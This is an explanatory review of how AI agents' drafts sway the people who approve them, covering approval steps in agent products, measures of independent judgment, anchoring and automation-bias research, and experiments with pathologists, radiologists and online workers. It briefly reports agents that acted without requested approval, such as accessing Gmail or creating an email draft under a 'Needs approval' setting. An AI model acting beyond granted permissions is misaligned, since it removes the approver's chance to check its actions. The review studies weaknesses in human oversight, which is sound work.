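# How AI-written drafts influence the people who approve and send them

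## How people approve AI-written drafts, and what an independent judgment would be

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes steps on someone's behalf, such as opening a mailbox, looking up an order or changing a file. Many agents write a draft, such as an email, a reply to a patient, a report or a piece of code, which the system holds until a person decides what to do with it. This is called the approval step. The person, called the approver, can send the draft, edit it or reject it, and anything sent goes out in the approver's name.

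Whether that agreement amounts to a decision is partly a legal question. Under article 22A of the UK's data protection law, a decision without "meaningful human involvement" counts as solely automated, and the regulator, the ICO, requires the involvement to be active, more than a "rubber stamp". It is also an empirical question whether people weigh each case and happen to agree with the draft, or agree because the draft is there.

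### One approval from start to finish

In an invented example, a customer tells an online lamp shop that a $120 lamp arrived with a cracked shade, attaches a photo and asks for a refund. The message comes 40 days after delivery, and the shop's terms allow refunds for 30 days. An AI agent reads the message, finds the order, checks the terms and writes a polite 90-word refusal that cites the 30-day limit. The shop's software then holds the refusal in a queue for approval, displayed under the customer's message.

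The manager opens the queue late in the afternoon. If the reply box had been empty, she would have offered half, $60, because the request came late and the lamp still works, but the photo shows damage from shipping. Instead, she sees a finished refusal with nothing wrong in it. She can send it with one click, edit it by replacing the refusal with an offer and adjusting the sentences around it, or reject it and write her own reply.

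*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a scheme for work that people and agents share, also lets a reviewer abstain or pass the matter to someone else. It keeps the agent's draft, the human's final version and the reason for the change as separate records, so an organisation can later find out what its approvers changed, which it could not do if it stored only what it sent.

### Where approval steps exist now

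The agent system in *Magentic-UI* (2025) automatically checks which actions need a person's consent, and the examples in its instructions include sending an email, submitting a form and making a purchase. Commercial products are less consistent about asking. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five of them in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for explicit approval of every action that its permission settings covered, while its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, accessed Gmail without asking. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking the user, even under a setting called "Needs approval".

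Patient portals, the websites where patients write to their clinics, work much like the lamp shop. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which the clinician sees an AI draft with the patient's message and either works from the draft or writes a reply from scratch.

Coding agents may ask for approval dozens of times within one task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which the agent stops partway and requests permission to run a command or modify the code. The developer then has to check both the code and the actions the agent takes while producing it, because a command can delete data and leave no trace in the code. Among the 203 developers surveyed, those who were careful with the code often did not take the same care with the actions. Emails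 also need both checks, since the wording may be fine but the recipient wrong.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that 15 of the 21 production agent systems it examined paused for human approval as of April 2026. Approvers saw anything from a bare "Allow this action?" to the raw text of a command to a full view of every changed line. What they see limits what they can judge. If the manager's queue showed the refusal without the customer's photo, she could not judge the case, however diligent she was.

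*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. The agent carries out routine actions by itself. Before a medium-risk action, it notifies the user and leaves a short window, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel. Before a risky or irreversible action, it stops and waits for approval. If the user is away, a medium-risk action therefore goes ahead without their approval, while a risky one waits until they return. Some products have also moved approvals from people to software. Since August 2026, new sessions of Anthropic's coding agent on several plans have by default used an automated classifier to allow or block each action, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

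### Two tests of independent judgment

An approver's judgment is independent if it follows the facts of the case and would not change merely because the approver had seen a different draft. If the facts stay the same and only the draft changes, the substance of the reply that goes out should stay the same. It should change when the facts change enough to call for a different reply, even if the draft does not.

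The tests concern the reply the manager sends, regardless of which button she presses. An independent manager offers the customer $60 whichever draft she gets. She edits the refusal into a $60 offer, sends a draft that already offers $60 untouched, and cuts a full refund to $60. If the lamp had instead arrived intact and the customer had dropped it, she would send the refusal unchanged.

Neither test is enough alone. A manager who offers everyone half without reading the messages would make the same offer whatever the draft said, but she would also ignore any change in the facts. Another manager may offer more when the courier is to blame and less when the customer is, yet for the same complaint offer $40 after seeing a draft that refuses a refund and $80 after seeing one that gives a full refund. She responds to both the facts and the draft, so independence in this sense is a matter of degree.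 The $40 difference measures the draft's influence, which psychologists would call anchoring.

A draft can also give the manager a fact she lacked, such as that the customer has had three refunds this year. If she then refuses, she hasn't failed the change-of-draft test, because the facts before her have changed. A harder problem is that nobody can run this test on a single decision, since the manager can read the customer's message for the first time only once. Researchers instead give different drafts at random to many people and compare the averages. This shows how much the drafts influenced the group, but not which people they influenced.

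The ICO instead asks whether a person can exercise real influence over a decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The lamp-shop manager meets all of these conditions but could still fail both tests. She needs the power to change the draft to judge it independently, but having that power isn't evidence that she did.

### Two ways an approval can fail

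An approver can fail by letting a harmful or false draft through. Suppose the agent had cited a 14-day limit that isn't in the shop's terms, and the manager sent the refusal anyway. Anyone could find the mistake by checking the terms. An approver can also fail by sending a sound draft that differs from what she would have said herself, as when the manager sends the correct refusal instead of offering $60, as she would have done. No document would show this to be an error, but the customer is $60 worse off, and the agent has in effect made the shop's decision. Over a few hundred messages, the shop's practice on late refunds becomes whatever the agent tends to write.

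The terms researchers usually use apply only to false or harmful drafts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both definitions require a right answer, and the late refund case has no single right answer because a refusal, a half refund and a full refund are all defensible.

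Sending the refusal may not always be a failure. The manager may read it, think about the 30-day limit, and decide that the shop should hold to its rule. The draft would then have given her a reason to change her mind, as a colleague might have. The change-of-draft test helps check whether this happened. If she would have sent a half-refund draft just as readily, the rule was probably not her reason for sending the refusal.

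### Why a high approval rate proves little

Agreeing with a good draft is not a bias. Suppose 96 of 100 drafts match what the manager would have written. If she judges every case for herself, she approves those 96 unchanged, and if she never reads any, she approves all 100. Her judgment changes the outcome for only four drafts, and you can't tell which four from the number of approvals.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, state the general rule: when a person's first answer and the AI's advice already match, nobody can infer reliance from the final answer. Such matches are common. In the ten sets of decisions that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed, among them medical diagnoses and judgments of fake videos, the human and the AI disagreed in only about a third of cases. Hence many experimenters record the person's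 own answer before showing the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds that prior answer into its definition of reliance. Others count the switch fraction, which Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe as how often people drop their initial answer for the AI's.

Approval rates from working systems need the same caution. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. It suspects that users click reflexively, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Either explanation could produce this rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that a system could learn from a user who always approves web searches and stop asking about them. That is sensible if the user was reading the requests, but the system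 would also stop asking a user who approved them without looking.

Light checking can be rational. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) counts one lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. A full check takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saves time only when more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contain an error. The reviewer in this experiment was an AI model, and when told the error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four cases. The same arithmetic would apply to a person, but it depends on knowing the error rate. When the true rate was 30% and the experimenters told the reviewer it was 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft. A manager who skips the check because errors are rare may be using her time well, but she is still not judging the case.

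### Four measures

Suppose the lamp shop's agent writes 200 drafts in a month, 180 good and 20 bad. The manager changes 30 of them before sending. Twelve of her changes repair bad drafts, nine make good drafts worse, and nine only alter a greeting.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edit rate | Share of drafts that the approver changes at all before sending | 30 of 200, or 15% |
| Retention | Share of a draft's content that survives into the version sent | 72 of a draft's 90 words, or 80% |
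| Catch rate | Share of bad drafts that the approver corrects or stops | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of good drafts that the approver wrongly stops or changes for the worse | 9 of 180, or 5% |

The edit rate is easy to collect, but it can mislead. Another manager who changed 30 greetings and corrected no errors would also have an edit rate of 15%, but her catch rate would be zero. Retention can mislead too, since changing "cannot" to "can" in a 90-word refusal keeps 99% of the words but reverses the decision. Ibrahim and colleagues propose comparing versions by meaning as well as wording, at the level of sentences and paragraphs. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* has the reviewer mark whether an edit preserved the draft's intent, which separates edits that refine a decision from edits that replace it.

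A manager's catch rate is meaningful only alongside her false-alarm rate. If she stopped every draft, she would catch all the bad ones, but her false-alarm rate would be 100%. If the two rates are equal, she is choosing which drafts to stop no better than chance. Signal detection theory, which *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies to people working with automated detectors, separates sensitivity, the ability to tell good from bad, from the threshold at which someone acts. The threshold can change while sensitivity stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyzed 4,551 judgments by AI models that were checking other work. Elaborate records of procedure made some of the checkers reject correct work but did not make the checkers miss more errors, and a plain accuracy score did not reveal the shift.

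### What each kind of evidence can show

None of the four measures detects when a sound draft has replaced the answer the approver would have written. To detect this, researchers compare approved drafts with what people write unaided. They also give writers an assistant that favours one opinion and check whether the text, and sometimes the writer's own stated view, shifts. When the assistant's slant is assigned at random, this second method comes close to a test in which only the draft changes.

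Measuring how often approvers catch bad drafts requires knowing which drafts are bad, so catch rates come mainly from experiments with planted errors. The researcher can put an error into a correct draft, or leave the draft alone and change the case file so that the draft no longer matches it, which is the change-of-facts test. Participants in these experiments usually have less at stake than a clinician or a manager does. Records from working systems cover real jobs and large numbers of drafts, but they often do not show whether each draft was good or what the approver would have written without it. People have signed court filings and police reports that contained AI errors, which proves that false drafts get through in serious settings. These cases cannot give a rate, because nobody has counted the documents without errors.

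Experiments on simpler decisions, such as a diagnosis given before and after seeing an AI's answer, show most clearly when people change their answers. A letter is harder to score, since its reader may accept one sentence and doubt the next. Psychological theories of anchoring, automation bias (accepting a wrong output because a machine produced it) and habituation (losing attention over many harmless items) predict when approval should be weakest. Trials of remedies also test these explanations. For example, if managers who write down an offer before opening the draft hold to $60, and managers who open the draft first do not, then the order caused the difference.

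## What psychology predicts about checking a ready-made draft

A starting value can pull people's estimates toward it, even when the value is random. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune, numbered 0 to 100, in front of participants. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

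People can also produce the starting value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there.

### How strong the pull is

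Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, found a way to put a number on the effect. One group of students estimated 15 quantities unaided. The researchers took a low and a high value from those answers, at the 15th and 85th percentiles, and used them as anchors for other students. The anchoring index is then:

(median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

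An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. The wheel experiment gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. *What have I just done?* reports that the anchors for the length of the Mississippi were 70 and 2,000 miles. The median estimates were 300 and 1,500 miles, so the index is (1,500 − 300) ÷ (2,000 − 70), or 0.62. In the lamp shop, median offers of $40 after a refusal and $80 after a full $120 refund would give (80 − 40) ÷ (120 − 0), or 0.33.

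Jacowitz and Kahneman's average was 0.49. *Fooling with facts* (2019) found 0.61 in an online experiment whose anchors were relevant hints, often the past value of the quantity being estimated. The paper suggests that this relevance explains the higher figure. An AI draft is closer to such a hint than to a random number from a spun wheel, because the agent has at least read the message.

The anchoring effect has replicated well. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated the United Nations question with anchors of 12 and 65 and got mean estimates of 26 and 48. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average gap between high-anchor and low-anchor groups at about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. It found smaller effects, or none, when the anchor was random, when people saw a number without comparing anything to it, and when they had incentives or help to resist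 it. So the 1974 result on payments looks too pessimistic as a general rule.

### Why a starting value pulls

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was that people start at the anchor and adjust too little. In the usual version of this account, people adjust only until they reach a value that seems acceptable. Suppose the lamp-shop manager would find any offer between $40 and $80 acceptable. She stops at $40 if she starts from a refusal and at $80 if she starts from a full refund. A draft that already offers $50 passes her first check, so she sends it as it is.

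Strack and Mussweiler objected in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997) that anchors also work when they are plausible from the start, which adjustment does little to explain. They proposed that comparing something with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and that these facts are still in mind when the person makes the estimate. They called this selective accessibility. A manager who asks herself whether a refusal is right thinks of the 40 days and of the lamp still working. If the draft had offered a refund, she would have thought of the cracked shade in the photo.

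To test the idea, they asked 32 students to compare a landmark with a high or low anchor, for example whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller or shorter than 150 metres (high) or 25 metres (low). Some students then estimated its height and others its width. When both questions concerned the same dimension, estimates after the high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations. When the dimension changed, they differed by only 0.24. If the number alone had caused the effect, changing the dimension should not have mattered.

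Later tests have not fully supported either explanation. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of the theory's main findings. But Bahník and Strack, in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, found a pattern that fits the theory. People who compared New York's average annual temperature with 102 °F later gave higher estimates for winter but not for summer, presumably because people think of hot days anyway when asked about summer.

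*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested the older explanation, that people adjust away from the anchor step by step and stop too soon. If that were right, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. Across four preregistered studies with 898 people, they did not. In one study, people under time pressure answered in about 4 seconds and the rest in about 10, yet the anchors influenced both groups about equally. The researchers also regard selective accessibility as falsified, and would keep the adjustment model only in a version that lets people move back and forth.

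Anchoring is real, but its cause is unsettled, so a remedy that relies on one cause may not work. For example, giving the manager more time per draft should help if she stops adjusting too soon, but the direct tests found no benefit from more time. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes another cause, that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. If that is right, the manager would more readily soften the wording of a refusal than replace it with an offer.

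### When moving toward the draft is reasonable

A separate line of research starts with people who already have an answer. They make an estimate, see someone else's, and may revise their own. The weight they put on the advice is:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives the example of a student who guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, while an adviser says 1830. If the student changes the guess to 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.27. The average weight among Yaniv's 30 students was also 0.27.

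They would have done better to move further toward the adviser's guess. The canal opened in 1869, so the student's guess was 36 years too late and the adviser's was 39 years too early, and the midpoint misses by less than two years. Errors often cancel like this when two people are about equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats a weight of 50%, which means moving halfway toward the advice, as rational. Across its 129 datasets, people moved 32% of the way toward advisers described as poor, 37% toward those described neutrally and 48% toward those described as good.

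The two measures can coincide. A manager who starts at $60 and gives the draft a weight of one third ends at $40 after a refusal and at $80 after a full refund, so her anchoring index is also one third. That result could reflect either a bias or a sensible use of advice, depending on whether the draft carries information. The wheel carried no information. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, argues that people with good reason to think an AI accurate are using information when they follow it, even when it is wrong.

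This defence works best for questions with a right answer. If the draft says that the lamp arrived 40 days ago and the manager remembers 30, she should give the draft some weight. But there is no true figure for how generous to be about a late refund, so her errors and the agent's can't cancel out. Yet Bailey and colleagues found that, when people knew nothing special about the adviser, they took more advice on subjective and uncertain questions than on factual ones.

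An average weight can also hide what individuals do. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats an older warning that a mean weight of 0.3 may mix people who ignore the advice with people who adopt it fully. This matters more for letters than for dates, because a manager can move a date partway toward the advice but must either send a refusal or not.

In both anchoring and advice experiments, people stay too close to where they started. The starting point is a number someone gave them in anchoring experiments and their own estimate in advice experiments, so the findings only appear to conflict. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring on one's own first estimate among the reasons people discount advice. Yaniv's explanation for the discounting is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Someone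 who opens a finished draft is in the reverse position, because she can read the draft's reasons but has not yet worked out any of her own.

### Trusting the machine

Anchoring can occur whether a person or a machine wrote the draft, so a refusal written by a junior colleague should influence the manager too. But automation bias depends on her trusting the software, so it should weaken if she believes that a person wrote the draft.

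Researchers divide its errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output despite evidence against it, as when the manager sends the refusal with the false 14-day limit while the shop's terms are open on her screen. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. Suppose the customer had also mentioned a bare wire in the lamp's base and the draft did not address it. Every sentence in the draft could still be true, so the manager may read it for mistakes and never notice the unanswered safety complaint.

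Automation complacency is a failure to monitor a system closely enough, usually one that has worked well so far. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and traced both to attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and it affects experts as well as novices. Practice alone does not remove it, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. Much of this research comes from cockpits and control rooms, where operators watch instruments while doing something else. A manager approving drafts between phone calls is in a similar position, except that no draft is sent until she approves it.

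### Many good drafts and few bad ones

Habituation can reduce attention even when a reviewer doesn't trust the drafts. People respond less to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence, and their response tends to recover when the stimulus changes. The hundredth approval request should therefore get less attention than the first, particularly if the requests all look alike, and an unfamiliar layout should restore some of that attention.

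A rested person can still miss errors because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Later work by Wolfe's group traced much of this to people needing more evidence before reporting a target, since people also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare.

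We can't assume the same rates hold for drafts, but if they did, an agent that got half of 1,000 drafts wrong would produce 500 bad ones, and 35 would get past the approver. An agent that got 1% wrong would produce 10 bad ones, and 3 would get past. The more accurate agent would still be much safer, but the approver's catch rate would fall from 93% to 70%. A test full of errors would therefore overstate the share she catches at work, where errors are rarer.

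### How approving a text might change the approver's mind

The manager may also come to believe what she sends. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which writers' opinions moved toward an AI's. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the experiments, named three possible mechanisms but said the experiments could not distinguish between them.

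Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of having acted against one's own view, which people can relieve by changing the view. In a classic experiment, *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959), students were paid to tell someone that a dull task had been fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20, who had a good excuse for the lie. Similarly, a manager who would have offered $60 but sends a drafted refusal may decide afterwards that a strict limit is fair.

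According to self-perception theory, people infer what they think from what they have done, much as an observer would, especially when their own view is weak. This doesn't require them to feel discomfort. After sending fifty refusals, a new manager may conclude that she is strict about deadlines. In biased scanning, the third mechanism, working through one side's arguments makes them easier to recall later. This resembles selective accessibility over a longer period.

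All three should be weaker for someone who only clicks "send" than for someone who writes. Biased scanning requires her to think about the arguments, which she can't do without reading them. Dissonance requires her to feel responsible for the message. Her name at the bottom may be enough for that, but she can also tell herself that the software wrote it, an excuse much like the $20.

### From a single number to a page of prose

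In most anchoring experiments, people estimate a number. There is little evidence on how words act as anchors, and it is mixed. In *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*, 58 people compared the average weight of Czechs with "a very heavy person" or "a very light person". The median estimate was 65 kilograms in both groups, so the words had no visible effect. But *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences* found a large effect of positive and negative anchors when people read short scenarios and rated how the main character felt. That task is more like judging a customer's complaint than estimating weight is, but it is still quite different from editing a reply.

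The form of the answer also matters. In a laboratory study by Röseler and colleagues, the anchoring effect disappeared when people chose between two options instead of typing a number. The study had only 60 participants, so this is weak evidence, but choosing between "approve" and "reject" looks more like that task than like the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

Other differences should give a draft more influence than an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman's participants had to produce their own answer, and saying 45 took no more work than saying 25. The manager can send the refusal with one click but would have to rewrite several sentences to make an offer. A draft also supplies reasons and sets the topics, so it can influence what she considers as well as what she decides. If she sends the refusal without reading it, anchoring can't explain the result, because she made no judgment for the draft to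 influence.

The research on numbers gives good grounds to expect some influence from a draft, especially on amounts, dates and scores, but it can't be used to estimate how large the influence will be on a whole letter.

### Where the predictions differ

The theories lead to different expectations about who is most at risk and what would help.

| Explanation | Who should be most affected | A general warning that drafts can be wrong | Deciding before opening the draft |
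|---|---|---|---|
| Too little adjustment | People who would accept a wide range of replies | Helps if they then move further from the draft | Helps, since they start from their own answer |
| Selective accessibility | People with few facts of their own about the case | Does little unless it brings opposing facts to mind | Helps, since other facts come to mind first |
| Automation bias and complacency | Busy people with a usually reliable agent | Does little | Helps only with points they have checked |
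| Habituation and rare errors | People with long queues and few bad drafts | Wears off, and may raise false alarms | Does little for errors in the details |
| Attitude change through writing | People with weak opinions, under self-perception | Depends on the mechanism | Helps, by giving them a position to return to |

Seniority should offer little protection against anchoring on a draft. A textbook chapter, *Anchoring effect*, describes a study in which trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience were still influenced by the sentence a prosecutor demanded. Knowing the specific answer should help more. Strack and Mussweiler expected no anchoring in someone who already knows how long the Mississippi is, and in Yaniv's study the more knowledgeable students discounted advice more. A manager who has handled this customer before should therefore be less swayed by a draft than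 one who has only handled many other customers. Personality seems to be no guide to who resists anchoring, according to *Bayes Factors show evidence against systematic relationships between the anchoring effect and the Big Five personality traits*, so a shop could not pick resistant approvers with a questionnaire.

Whether warnings reduce anchoring depends largely on where the anchor comes from. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* argues that people adjust with effort from anchors they generate themselves, and that warnings and payments can improve this adjustment, but that anchors supplied by others work through a different process. A draft is supplied by someone else, so an instruction to "check carefully" should achieve little. Asking for specific counterarguments has better support. When Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer had experts list arguments against an anchor,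 its effect shrank. For the manager, this would mean writing down why a refusal might be wrong before she sends it.

Deciding before reading the draft has the broadest support among the theories, but it has a drawback. Yaniv et al. (2012) argue that people who already hold an opinion give too little weight to others' opinions and lose accuracy as a result. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, people missed an average of 13% of the possible gain in accuracy, even with feedback on every trial. A manager who has settled on $60 may dismiss a draft that correctly lists three earlier refunds. She may also miss an error in a draft she agrees with. If she has already decided to refuse and the draft is a refusal, she has little reason to check whether the limit in it should be 14 days or 30.

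## Experiments on decisions made after seeing an AI's answer

Most of the experiments below use medical images or predictions about people, and the AI's answer is a single number or label. They show clearly that an AI's answer changes people's decisions, but it is harder to establish whether people were wrong to let it.

### Pathologists who judged the same images twice

Before a laboratory runs a genetic test on a tumour, someone estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are cancerous, because a sample with too few can give a false negative. Pathologists usually do this by eye, and their estimates vary widely. For *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues recruited 28 people who work with such samples: 25 pathologists, two trainees and one non-physician. More than half had over 15 years' experience.

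Each expert first judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working cell-detection program, very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. With its help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

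The researchers then asked how much each number contributed to the final estimate. They fitted this equation:

final estimate = constant + (a × own first estimate) + (b × AI's estimate)

| Images | Weight on own estimate (a) | Weight on AI's estimate (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Without countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| With countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Suppose an expert's first estimate was the same for two images, but the AI's estimate was 10 points higher for one. Her final estimate for that image would be about 4 points higher on average without the countdown, and nearly 5 points higher with it. A separate measure of reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, also rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure.

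Rosbach and colleagues counted harmful changes of mind using a threshold of 25% cancerous cells, the share that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with the AI (7%), an expert moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also lay. In 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one. By this measure the AI harmed slightly more judgments than it helped, even though it reduced the average error. The 7% is a share of all judgments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. Harmful changes were no more common under time pressure, but their average error rose from 19 to 28 points.

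One weakness is that nobody judged the images twice without the AI. Even experts who ignored the AI would have changed their answers somewhat in the second round, often toward its estimates, because the experts' answers and the AI's estimates both follow the true percentage. Some of the 0.44 weight and some of the 38 reversals may therefore be ordinary variation. The weight on the AI was 0.74 when its estimate was more accurate than the expert's first one and 0.30 when it was less accurate, but a fresh look at the image could produce a similar pattern even if experts couldn't tell when the AI was more accurate.

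Experts' reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or 0.18 from the lowest band to the highest. Seniority may therefore give more protection here than the earlier result on judges and prosecutors' demands suggests, though the lowest band contained only two people. Relying less on the AI also means ignoring some of its good advice.

### Changing who answers first

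*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters if people see an AI's answer before or after forming their own view. It shouldn't matter if they use the answer purely as information. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the output and could revise their diagnosis.

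The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the group that saw the AI's answer immediately and 89% in the group that gave their own answer first. Most findings were plainly absent, so agreement was easy and the gap looks small. When the AI marked a finding as present, the two groups agreed with it 71% and 65% of the time, respectively. Almost all of this difference came from findings that were not urgent. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%.

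The display gave the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage and added a red triangle at 60% or above. Findings at 59% and 61% have almost the same support, so a radiologist who used the percentage sensibly should treat them alike. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 20% of the findings just below 60% and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%. The second group revised only 70 of its 10,560 diagnoses, so much of its increase probably reflects real differences between the findings. The larger increase in the first group is better evidence that the triangle influenced people.

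Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer were no more accurate than those who saw it immediately. They were right on 90% of findings, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. On findings where radiologists seldom disagree, those who answered first did better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and worse when it was right (94% against 96%). They took about as long as the other group, but found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36%. With so few participants, any of the accuracy differences could be due to chance. Still, the pattern is consistent with advice research, which predicts that people who have already decided will dismiss some good advice along with the bad.

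*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question with prose, using AI summaries of customer reviews. The study showed 278 people four Amazon products. For each, participants read the product description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and then whichever they had not yet seen. They rated the product on a five-point scale after every step. The researchers had rewritten real summaries into positive and negative versions that covered the same topics, changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use", for example.

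On average, a summary shifted attitudes toward its verdict by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. Reviews had about the same influence in either position. Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones. In the fitted model, a negative summary shown first shifts attitudes by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 for a positive one.

The order effect that Wang and colleagues call anchoring has a simpler explanation. A summary tells people less once they have read reviews, so they have less reason to change their ratings. The analysis measured how much ratings shifted after each source. A test of anchoring would compare the final ratings of people who had read the same material in opposite orders. If those ratings matched, the order would have affected only when people formed their opinions.

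The participants also often misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases. An approver's claim that a draft didn't influence her is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

### Anchoring or reasonable deference?

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, argue that people who follow an AI's wrong answer are often anchored to it. In their model, a person facing a yes-or-no question combines the evidence in the case, the AI's answer and her prior expectation:

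odds of "yes" = (evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each ratio measures how strongly that source favours "yes" over "no". A rational person takes every source at face value, so all three exponents are 1. Anchoring means β is greater than 1, which gives the AI's answer too much weight. A higher β makes agreement with the AI more likely, so the researchers measured anchoring by the rate of agreement.

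Rastogi and colleagues had 47 online workers predict whether students would pass a course, using facts such as absences and past failures. They told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate, and in the 15 practice cases it was. In the 36 test cases it was right only 58.3% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its correct predictions. Workers disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% of the time when they had 25. The researchers concluded that time helps people adjust away from the anchor, which here was the AI's prediction.

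Collins objects that disagreement does not show whether people started from the AI's answer and adjusted too little, or deferred to the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to. The workers had reason to defer, since the researchers had told them the AI was accurate and then shown them practice cases that confirmed it.

The researchers' equation shows why the objection is serious. Suppose the AI is equally accurate on passes and failures, the student's record favours "fail" by 4 to 1, and the workers had no prior expectation. If the AI's stated accuracy is 85%, its "pass" gives odds of 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or 5.7 to 1, in favour of "pass". A worker who believes the stated accuracy and weighs everything correctly gets 5.7 ÷ 4, or 1.4 to 1 in favour of "pass", so she agrees with the AI. A second worker suspects that the accuracy is only 58%, which reduces the odds from the AI's answer to 1.4 to 1,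 but she overweights that answer with a β of 5. She gets 1.4⁵ ÷ 4, or about 1.3 to 1, and also agrees. Both workers type "pass", although only the second is anchored.

A second experiment, with 479 workers, included a group that never saw the AI's predictions. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, this group answered correctly 62% of the time, compared with 36% to 44% for the four groups that saw the predictions. One of those four had the same 25 seconds per case as the unaided group and still got only 37.5% right, so the extra mistakes came from seeing the wrong predictions rather than from lack of time.

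Yet overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, because the AI helped when it was right. Collins points out that whatever made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow correct ones. He thinks people more often rely on AI too little than too much, and cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two did alone.

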